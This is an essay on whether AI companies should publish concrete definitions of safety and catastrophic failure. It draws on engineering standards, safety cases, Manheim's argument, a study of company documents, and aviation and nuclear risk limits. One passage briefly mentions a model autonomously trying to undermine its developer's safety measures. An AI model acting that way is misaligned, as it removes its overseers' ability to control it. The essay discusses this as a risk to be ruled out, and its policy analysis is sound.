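# Whether AI developers should publicly define safety, and what the definitions should contain

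## What a definition of safety contains

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) commonly describe their systems as safe, often without saying what would count as unsafe. The question is whether they should have to publish concrete definitions of safety and catastrophic failure, and what those definitions should contain. Timing also matters, because a company whose product might kill thousands of people has much less room to learn from a failure and correct its definition afterwards than one whose worst failure is small.

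Engineers have had a working definition of safety for decades. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", wording that dates from a 1986 guide. A later edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the older wording to AI almost unchanged, adding only that the harm is caused by the use of AI.

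A bicycle helmet illustrates the terms. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For the helmet, it is mostly head injury. Severity is how bad the injury is, from a bruise to a fatal fracture. Likelihood depends on how much the wearer rides, how often riders fall, and the chance that a falling rider can avoid or soften the blow. Risk combines severity and likelihood. No helmet brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, and for what use. A bicycle helmet that is safe for riding to work is not safe for motorcycle racing.

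ISO/IEC advise against the phrase "safety helmet" and prefer "protective helmet". The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and the word often adds no information.

Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. Suppose one machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing one person, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a thousand. Both have 0.001 expected deaths a year, but many people would accept the first machine and refuse the second. The product doesn't distinguish between them, which is one reason to follow ISO/IEC in stating what is acceptable for both severity and likelihood.

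Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement that measurement alone cannot settle. ISO/IEC tie acceptability to society's current values, technical feasibility and cost, and want the acceptable level reviewed as technology improves. For one class of electrical system, an entry in the IEC's vocabulary leaves what counts as intolerable risk to be decided "case by case". A developer that sets the level alone is deciding for people who may get none of the benefit. Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and wants the people exposed to it, or regulators on their behalf, to take part in the decision.

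### Seven parts of a usable definition

Before an outsider can apply a definition of safety to a particular system, the definition has to settle seven things.

1. The harms counted. ISO/IEC count harm to people, property and the environment. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a January 2023 workshop, sort AI harms by who suffers them: individuals (a car crash), groups (a hiring system that discriminates against women) or society at large (a system that radicalises part of the population). They also list four rival meanings of a "safe" AI system. It might do no harm to humans, do more good than harm, do less harm than the system it replaces, or merely have the potential to do less harm in future. A driverless car could easily meet the third standard and fail the first.

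2. The severity at which they count. The engineering definition of harm has no floor, so a bruise is a harm. A definition of catastrophe needs a floor, in deaths, injuries or money. It also needs a rule for adding up. Einarsson and colleagues give the case of a social media feed that leaves one user a little unhappier with their body, which looks minor, and then of the same feed reaching millions of users every day, which they call catastrophic.

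3. How the harm must be linked to the system. When a driverless car steers into a wall, the link is direct. When a doctor follows bad advice from a diagnostic program, a human decision stands in between. Habli wants both kinds of link considered, along with causes further back, such as how a developer collected its training data. He also separates accidents from malicious harm, which engineers treat as a security matter. That line is awkward for AI, since a person who uses a chatbot to help build a weapon does so on purpose, and a definition limited to accidents would leave the case out. ISO/IEC include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict.

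4. The likelihood tolerated. Naming a number here does not by itself make the standard strict. The essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* discusses an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks) that is "less than 50% likely to kill more than a billion people". That phrase gives a severity and a likelihood, and no aircraft engineer would recognise it as safety. The essay's own point is that anyone who could meet the bar with a really powerful system could probably push the odds of disaster far lower.

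5. The context of use. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* makes an objection out of this part: AI is like a laptop, neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and only its applications can be either. The same piece grants that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot. The objection works against calling a model safe with no use in view, which is a real habit. According to Habli, developers of general-purpose models often avoid specifying a context deliberately. But "open-ended use by anyone who signs up" is also a context, and a developer that releases a chatbot to the public has chosen it.

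6. The test. ISO/IEC want standards to include guidance on test methods, on the risk assessment procedure and on documenting its outcome. Testing is hard for AI because, as Habli explains, there is a gap between what people want from the system and any specification exact enough to check. Even a good test yields a degree of confidence and never certainty, so it matters who runs it and how much confidence they ask for.

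7. What happens if the system fails the test. The engineering answer is to reduce the risk until it becomes tolerable. ISO/IEC put a change of design first, then guards and protective devices, and only then information for users, because people may not follow instructions. Their guide is addressed to people who draft standards, and it attaches no penalty. For an AI developer the consequence could be a delayed release, restricted access or a halt to training. If a definition names no consequence, a developer can fail its own test and carry on.

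### The documents that hold the definitions

Most of the companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define frontier developers by computing power, revenue or both. These companies usually define severe harm in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

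Such policies, and proposals for regulating them, use two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards once a system has it, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A system may have a dangerous ability and still pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards work, and a list of dangerous abilities does not specify how much risk the developer is willing to accept.

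A safety case is the argument that a system meets the standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the practice in 1965. A full safety case covers a system from early development until it goes out of service. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), says the developer has to show that its product does not exceed maximum risk thresholds "set by the regulator". If no regulator has set thresholds, the developer sets the standard as well as making the argument.

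*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a possible early safety case for a current model in widespread, open-ended use. The central claim is that the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim down into a set of capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. This argument works only until a model crosses a line, after which the developer has to argue from safeguards instead.

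The strength of a safety case also depends on the argument for its top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument from thresholds, in which the developer estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a tolerable level. It also describes an argument from guidelines, which has roughly two premises: the system follows the developer's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. This second argument is logically valid, but it depends on the second premise, which nobody outside the company can check if the framework doesn't define unacceptable risk.

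### Why the word is disputed

Much of the disagreement over "AI safety" is about which harms count and how severe they must be. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word "safety" has come to cover more kinds of harm and less severe ones. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how words for harm expand in meaning. His examples include "bullying", which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to include adults at work and intimidation online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and milder behaviour such as single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep.

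The baseline definition of AI safety comes from engineering. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) write that for decades system safety meant reducing physical harm to humans, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Against that baseline, Fearnley and Habli count algorithmic bias as horizontal creep, in which a concept expands to cover new kinds of harm. A hiring system that unfairly rejects applicants because of skewed training data does no physical harm to people or property, yet British government papers on AI safety list bias among their concerns. Fearnley and Habli also count human extinction as horizontal creep. Their example of vertical creep, in which a concept expands to cover milder harms, is emotional wellbeing. Harm to health used to mean death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma, but researchers now propose to test chatbots for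 their effect on users' moods and general mental health.

Their evidence consists of quotations from governments, institutes and research papers, and they do not measure how common each sense of the word is. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If the starting point is engineering, extinction is a recent addition to the meaning of safety. But Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports that for most of the preceding decade "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, which would make bias the more recent addition. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed, telling him that the early work at universities and technology companies was always broad and that the British government tried to narrow it. The term's history will probably not settle which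 group has the better claim to it.

Some arguments for a narrow definition are practical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names. Albergotti compares a broad AI safety remit to asking the American workplace safety agency to take on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. Fearnley and Habli see similar drawbacks, but also see a benefit in a wider definition because it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean. They don't say whether the widening is good, but ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about their own conception. Habli's position seems to have changed. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024), a draft, called for AI safety to be "both expansive and specific" about harms, while the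 version he published a year later leaves open whether social harms belong under safety at all.

Official texts differ in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares Nelson's Blueprint with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. A model could be safe under the bill but fail the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems, or follow the Blueprint and still cause what the bill called critical harm.

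*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that researchers use the term "AI safety" more narrowly than they define it. Many would define it as work to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, but in practice people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic harms from future systems, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering. The paper cites mission statements, introductory essays and research agendas, including a 2021 paper that defines the field broadly and then emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". Researchers treat work on bias or privacy as marginal, even though it fits the broader definition.

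Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to use the broad definition. One of their reasons is that a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. Another is that a catastrophe-only definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. One objection is that the broad definition would draw attention away from the worst risks. They reply that work on catastrophe would still come first wherever it prevents the most harm, but would no longer get priority automatically. They leave open the empirical question of whether it does prevent the most harm, though they say they suspect it does not.

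The same mismatch can occur within a single company. The frameworks that *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes as its model concentrate on catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities. A developer that has checked only for these risks can tell the public that its product is safe, which most people will understand in the broader sense.

These disputes conflate three tasks. Defining the field of AI safety means deciding which research belongs to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do this, and their definition can't be used to tell whether a particular chatbot is safe enough to release. Defining a safe system requires specifying all seven parts, including the test and the consequence of failing it. Defining a catastrophe requires specifying only the harms, their severity and their link to the system. The question of what developers should have to publish is about safe systems and catastrophes,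 so it can be settled before researchers agree on the boundaries of their field. However, a company that defines catastrophe precisely enough to specify the number of deaths may still not have said how likely a catastrophe it is willing to accept.

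## The argument that a safety claim needs a stated failure

A company can call its model safe without having decided what an unsafe model would do. David Manheim, a risk and AI policy researcher, objected to this in a May 2023 forum post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. He was addressing a confusion he saw among people outside AI safety research, and he based his argument on ordinary engineering practice, in which engineers specify a product, build it, verify it and then put it into use. People thinking about safety tend to go straight to verification, asking whether the system works correctly before anybody has written down what "correctly" means.

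The argument runs as follows.

1. To verify a system is to check it against requirements.
2. A requirement has to be something the system could fail to meet, so whoever writes one has to settle what would count as failing.
3. General-purpose AI models have no such requirements. Nobody has set out what they must and must not do, or where people may and may not use them.
4. So nobody can check a claim that a general-purpose model is safe.

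Manheim's main example is a metal rod. A manufacturer might rate a rod to hold 500 kilograms for an hour, without bending past a set limit, at any temperature between freezing and 60°C (the figures are illustrative). A tester can heat the rod to 60°C, hang the weight on it and measure how far it bends. If it bends past the limit, it fails. The same rod might pass at room temperature, so a builder could use it in a house but not beside an engine. The manufacturer doesn't know how each buyer will use the rod, so it publishes the limits and the buyer compares them with what the house or the engine needs.

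Companies test language models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose testers ask a model in a hundred ways to write a fraudulent email, and it does so three times. Whether the model has passed depends on how many failures somebody decided to allow, and for which uses. According to Manheim, even the best audits of the time checked for a list of known problems and had no standard to compare the results with.

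The first premise of Manheim's argument needs correcting, because the requirements have to be about harm and not only about whether the system does its job. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a system can meet its requirements and still be dangerous, because harm can come from a system doing exactly what its designers intended. An ordinary requirement for an automated car is to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement for the same manoeuvre is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of other drivers would meet the first requirement and break the second.

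Khlaaf supports the third premise. She writes that general-purpose models have no defined context of use, and that they have so many possible uses that evaluating their safety is intractable. She thinks developers could define that context by borrowing the "operational design domain", which specifies it for automated cars.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) is less hopeful and concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement in which people use a model, including the operators and their procedures. An accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if its owner uses it to marginalise a group of people. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be part of safe air travel, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. If Dobbe is right, a developer can't repair the third premise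 by writing a better specification for the model alone.

His point seems to apply best to harms that depend on the setting, such as bad medical advice, which a doctor might catch and a frightened patient might not. It is less convincing for catastrophes. Helping somebody kill thousands of people is unacceptable in any setting, so a developer can name this failure in advance without knowing who the users will be. Some developers have since named such failures in their safety frameworks. For catastrophic harms, the third premise is therefore weaker than it was in May 2023, though it still holds for much of what people use chatbots for.

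### Objections and replies

In his post, Manheim also called a model unsafe if its developer released it without clearly indicating what people could safely use it for, verifying that it met a relevant standard, and telling people not to use it for anything else. This doesn't follow from the argument's premises, as several commenters pointed out.

One commenter imagined a rod that meets the safety standard for a car part, and then the same rod in a world where nobody has written the standard. The car is equally safe in both worlds, though the commenter still thought it would be foolish to use the rod without a standard. Another commenter pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though nobody has an explicit standard for whether one is safe. A simple website also doesn't become unsafe because its author never certified it.

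Manheim first replied that anyone who knows that a thing reliably injures people already has a clear idea of how it is unsafe. When the commenter pressed the difference between what is true and what people know, Manheim agreed and offered a new title, that systems nobody can reasonably claim to be unsafe in specific ways "cannot be claimed to be safe in those ways". The wording is awkward, since read literally it would rule out calling a thoroughly safe system safe. He explained the point more clearly with a made-up word. If someone says that a thing is "qwrgz", a listener can't agree or disagree and can only ask what it means. He thinks the same is true of "safe" when the speaker has no idea what "unsafe" would be.

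But people do share some idea of what "unsafe" means. The same commenter wrote that if a system killed 99% of life on Earth over ten years, almost everyone would call it unsafe with no further specification. Manheim agreed and took the example as support for his own argument, because it describes a failure informally but concretely. He said he would prefer even a vague description to the status quo. When people outside the field called a system "safe", they usually seemed to him to mean that nobody had yet convinced them it would fail and hurt anyone.

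The strongest objection to the original post concerns testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to get the model to do dangerous things and largely failed. A commenter argued that this failure is evidence of safety even without a stated standard, because ARC would have been more likely to succeed if the model were easier to make dangerous.

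The reasoning is Bayesian, which means revising an initial probability in light of a result. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, and that testers would discover the ability 80% of the time if it existed, but the testers find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability and the testers missed it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The chance that it does not have the ability is 0.8. The revised probability that it does is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8), a little under 5%.

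That calculation uses no official standard, so the commenter is right that testing without one can be informative. Manheim's earlier claim that "exploration or verification" of a model's safety is meaningless without a standard is too strong. In the comments he called such tests a great idea and added that running them implies that the model might do badly. He could also have pointed out that the calculation depends on a named failure. It gives no information about dangers that nobody looked for, and it doesn't show whether 5% is low enough.

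Other commenters doubted the value of standards. One wrote that standards for AI are impossible, and also unnecessary because engineers in many fields have had standards and drifted into disaster anyway. Manheim answered that this shows standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. The commenter then granted that standards work rather like checklists, which reduce the number of incidents without bringing it to zero, and suggested the name "AI safety baseline standard" so that no company could present compliance as proof of safety. Another worry was that developers would optimise for the test rather than for safety. Manheim again replied that he had never claimed a standard was enough.

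The argument still supports a narrower conclusion about what developers can justifiably claim. If a developer has no account of what would make its model unsafe in some respect, it has no basis for calling the model safe in that respect, even if the model is safe. The account can be informal and cover only some harms, as long as the developer limits its safety claim to those harms.

Comparative safety claims have to meet the same condition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a "marginal" safety claim, in which a developer argues that a system is at least as safe as the version it replaces. This avoids deciding how safe is safe enough, but the paper's example still names the misuse tests and consistency measures for comparing the two versions. One of Manheim's commenters mentioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-4 the safest model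 yet. Without such measures, a listener can't tell what Altman was comparing.

The argument so far does not require a developer to publish anything, because an engineer inside the company could check a model against a private list of failures. The case for publishing depends on whether people outside the company should also be able to check and object.

### What a definition lets people dispute

Suppose a developer publicly defines a catastrophe as an event in which its model contributes to at least 1,000 deaths. It says it will accept a one in 10,000 chance of such an event per year, and it cites a month of testing by outside biologists as its evidence.

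An economist could object that the list of harms leaves out a financial collapse. A public health official could say that 100 deaths is already a catastrophe. An actuary could work out that if ten companies each run this risk for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%, and call that too high. A biologist could accept every number and say that a month of testing is too short to support them. These four people disagree with different parts of the definition (the harms, the severity, the tolerated likelihood and the evidence), so the developer would have to answer each differently.

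If the developer had written only that it is committed to safety, they would have had nothing to contradict, and they might all have approved while each understood the word differently. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting held for the US National Science Foundation, records the range of meanings that participants gave to safety. For some it meant that a drone doesn't hit the ceiling, and for others it meant resistance to attackers or the avoidance of catastrophic failures. All of them could have signed a statement in favour of safe AI while working on unrelated problems.

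A safety claim can sound specific without stating what would count as failure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticises frontier developers for proposing to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" or autonomously try to undermine their safety measures. The developers don't define "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously", and they give no numbers. The paper contrasts this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the time. Nobody can yet measure a language model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe nearly that precisely, but a developer can still publish a target. Critics can then argue that the target is wrong or that the developer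 can't know whether it has met it.

A stated definition is useful even if it is complacent. In the comments on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post, one reader proposed that each company keep a web page with its views on the risks of powerful AI, and link to it whenever it used the words "catastrophe" or "AI safety". Even a page full of optimism would have satisfied the reader, because then "there would be a clear disagreement to highlight".

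### How three companies write about safety

Manheim presented no survey of what companies say, so the complaint might be unfair to them. The most direct evidence comes from *What is Safety?*, in which De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies they chose for their chatbots' market share. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each, and removed duplicates, marketing and material by outside authors. The collection, completed by July 2025, has 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help and research pages. They then applied critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how language gives some people authority and draws attention away from others. Two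 of them developed a list of themes using samples of the documents, and one of them coded the whole set.

They found that the companies mostly describe safety as a continuous cycle of testing, gradual release, monitoring and correction, which bears closely on Manheim's argument. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and can't predict every way people will use or abuse its technology. That is true, and a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release. But a process of improvement sets no point at which the model counts as having failed, so almost any incident can be treated as a lesson for the next round.

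De and colleagues found a similar gap over who is accountable for harm. The companies wrote at length about sharing responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but were much less definite about who would face consequences after an actual injury. They also often drew comparisons with dangerous industries, as when Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. A power station inspector can check a radiation reading against a written limit, so the analogy is only as good as the limit the AI company sets for its own evaluations.

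However, De and colleagues note that companies often published criteria and stages of testing for deciding whether a model was safe, citing Anthropic's "Red Line Capabilities" and AI Safety Levels. So at least one of the three companies has said what would count as unsafe, at least for catastrophic risks, contrary to the charge that developers never do.

The study cannot show how common the vague usage is, because it did not count how many of the 75 documents define safety. The search method would have made such a count hard to interpret anyway, since a page about data protection found under "trust" has no particular reason to define catastrophe. The study acknowledges that its readings are interpretive and do not generalise, that it had no access to internal documents, and that company language changes fast. It also began with a broad idea of safety that covers inclusion and equitable access,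 so it was likely to find more omissions than an aircraft engineer would.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI that draws partly on a 2025 work by Hao, reports that the company's executives presented safety as a matter of catastrophic risk and deflected attention from nearer problems such as job losses. De and colleagues, by contrast, found companies listing everything from bias to extinction. Both could be right about the material they cover. On this evidence, the habit Manheim complained of appears in the companies' general statements but is less pronounced in their formal policies on severe risks.

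### The cost of candour

A company might sensibly stay vague because its rivals will. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks companies for a much franker statement than a definition. They would say that they are trying to build AGI, that it could cause human extinction, and that they are building it because of specific circumstances. They would also say which verifiable observations would make them consider stopping.

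A commenter described what might happen to the first company to announce a catastrophic risk from its own AI. In the example, OpenAI announces a 10% chance of its AGI killing more than a billion people, while Meta keeps calling such talk fearmongering. Business customers would prefer Meta because it hadn't said its AI might end the world. In the worst case, OpenAI would be "directly in the firing line of regulators", who would treat Meta far more leniently even though it was building similar systems.

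Publishing what it regards as an unacceptable failure could also hurt a company in court, because if that failure happens, lawyers for the injured can quote the company's own words. A promise to take safety seriously would be much less useful to them. Companies do seem to think about liability. In one of the documents that De and colleagues analysed, Google advises governments to be cautious about liability and warns that the wrong rules might place blame unfairly or even make AI less safe.

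Another commenter doubted that candour would hurt a company so much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly put the chance of AI ending human civilisation at around 25%, and as far as the commenter knew, Anthropic had lost no significant business over it, so a paragraph on the company's website might not make much difference. The commenter also asked whether any company had ever faced extra regulation because it said its industry needed it, and nobody in the thread named one. This is only partly reassuring, because a published threshold with a consequence attached could force a company to delay a product, while a chief executive's guess in an interview doesn't commit the company to anything.

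Even if a company would lose many customers by being candid, that is an objection only to being candid alone. The commenters saw this and suggested that most of the leading companies publish their statements at the same time, though one worried that an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law. They did not propose legislation, which is the more obvious remedy. If a law required every frontier developer to publish a definition, customers could not switch to a rival that had published nothing, and the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

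Such a law would not remove the risk of lawsuits, and it would give companies a reason to write definitions they could never fail to meet. A developer could comply by publishing a definition of catastrophe as a billion deaths. The law would have to set some minimum content, such as a limit on how many deaths a developer can choose as its threshold. It would also have to cover the major competitors. If it covered developers in only one country, those elsewhere could stay silent, and the candid companies would have the same complaint as before.

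## How aviation and nuclear regulators defined catastrophic failure

Aviation law already sets minimum content for a definition of safety. Regulators have defined "catastrophic" and said how rare a catastrophic failure must be, so an aircraft manufacturer can't choose its own meaning. Nuclear regulators in the United States and safety regulators in Britain have also published figures, though their figures limit different things.

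### Severity classes for airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliner manufacturers to show that system failures with worse effects are less likely to happen. This binding regulation covers most equipment on the aircraft, from the fuel system to the stall warning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives voluntary guidance on how to comply, and manufacturers can propose another method. The guidance sorts failures into five classes.

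| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
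| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The regulation uses words, such as "extremely improbable" for a catastrophic failure, and the guidance gives figures for manufacturers who need to calculate. In the table, the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity from minor failures. Manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet the figure for minor failures.

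"Multiple deaths" means two or more. A failure that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely also counts as catastrophic, unless other FAA guidance makes an exception. A failure that kills two people on an airliner will often kill everyone on board, so a threshold of two deaths is not as low as it may seem. The classes depend on a failure's effects, not its cause, so a broken wire and a software error belong in the same class if both would bring the aircraft down.

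The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has almost the same requirements in a rule called CS 25.1309. Both regulators also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer has to assume that each part will break, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft to survive.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation that the British aviation authority made for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA and EASA both explain the reasoning.

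1. At the time, severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which makes one in every 10 million hours.
3. A new aircraft should do no worse than this, so all its systems together may cause a severe accident at most once in 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that would be catastrophic.
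5. If they share the allowance equally, each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The third step is a value judgement. It limits the accident rate a new design may add to the rate the public already lived with, though someone could reasonably have asked for half that rate.

The fourth step is a guess. EASA acknowledges that the authorities "assumed, arbitrarily" that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures. Checking an aircraft against the combined limit meant analysing every system on it first, which the British authority found impractical. The authorities therefore needed a number to set a limit for each failure, so that engineers could check one system at a time. But if an aircraft had a thousand such failures, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause a severe accident once in every million hours, the same rate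 as for all causes combined in the first step.

The limit also allows more failures than "one in a billion" suggests. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. One catastrophic failure at its limit then has about a 9% chance of happening during the fleet's life. If a hundred different failures were all at their limits, the fleet would have nine accidents on average. The FAA says its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed to these figures and to the rule against single failures have had an acceptable record in service.

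### How a manufacturer shows that it meets the limit

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to observe the rate directly. Manufacturers instead estimate it from how often the parts fail. Suppose losing all hydraulic pressure would be catastrophic, and an aircraft has two hydraulic systems. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure from parts already in use. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

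The calculation is valid only if the two systems are independent. If their pipes run side by side past a wheel, one burst tyre might cut both. If a manufacturer can't show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. The manufacturer would then have to move the pipes, even if its figures looked good.

The FAA also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on calculation. It warns that component failure rate data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and asks manufacturers to allow for this cautiously and to identify and justify their assumptions and data. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to comply. For a novel system without adequate data, a manufacturer can build extra caution into its analysis and then collect data once the aircraft is in service, which might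 later justify changes such as longer intervals between inspections.

The figures don't cover some causes of accidents. The definition of an external event includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. The FAA doesn't think it's feasible to quantify pilots' errors, though manufacturers can assume that pilots will take corrective action if it requires no exceptional skill. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots did not respond to a flight control malfunction as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond.

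### Three Mile Island and the nuclear safety goals

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been licensing reactors without publicly stating how much risk was acceptable. It started work on such a statement because of recommendations from the presidential commission that investigated the accident, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) by Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations.

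The NRC's safety policy took seven years to develop. *Task V.A Development of Safety Policy*, an NRC document, records that the agency published a discussion paper and a proposed policy in February 1982, and the final statement in August 1986. In between, it issued a version in 1983 and spent about two years evaluating it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) quoted the policy's general aim that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power plants.

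"Significant" could mean almost anything, so the NRC added two numerical goals.

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of being killed promptly in all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

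If an average person has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other kind of accident, the plant may add at most 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2 million. If the chance of dying of cancer is 1 in 500 a year, the plant may add at most 1 in 500,000. These goals compare nuclear power with ordinary dangers, such as car crashes and falls, whereas the Concorde calculation started from aviation's own record. The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and many people in the industry thought 1% was more appropriate.

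Neither goal limits how many people a single accident may kill. If 1,000 people live near one plant and a million live near another, and each of these people has a 1 in 2 million chance a year of dying in a reactor accident, both plants meet the goal for prompt deaths. But the expected number of deaths is 0.0005 a year at the first plant and 0.5 a year at the second. The goals define an acceptable risk for someone living near a plant, but not how large an accident must be to count as a catastrophe.

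It is also hard to calculate whether a plant meets them. An engineer has to follow an accident from a broken pump through damage to the fuel and a leak from the containment building, then estimate the wind, the radiation doses and how quickly people would leave. The NRC later adopted a subsidiary limit that applies to a much earlier step in this sequence. Under this limit, serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. With a hundred reactors running, this would allow about one such accident a century.

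Three Mile Island shows why a limit on core damage is useful. The accident damaged the reactor core but killed nobody promptly, so it would be included in a count of damaged cores but not in a count of prompt deaths. A limit on core damage therefore lets a regulator learn from a failure before people have died, and regulators in many other countries use one too.

### What critics said of the nuclear figures

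Travers explained that the safety goals influenced the NRC's other work, mainly its guidelines for deciding whether to require changes to existing plants. The goals were not a regulation, so a plant that missed one was not breaking the law for that reason alone.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised the calculations behind claims about nuclear risk. It compared plants that should have had similar results, such as Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee, which have the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely, but some recalculation reduced that to twice as likely. The group also pointed out that risk assessments rated a backup system for shutting down General Electric reactors as highly reliable, although its record in practice was much worse.

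The comparison between sister plants isn't conclusive, because two plants of the same design can have different equipment and a recalculation may correct a real mistake. But if recalculation can cut a plant's estimated risk by a factor of six, an estimate at half the numerical limit isn't very reassuring. The backup system is stronger evidence, because in that case the group compared a calculation with what had happened. The NRC's goals can't correct such errors, but they give critics a reason to look for them.

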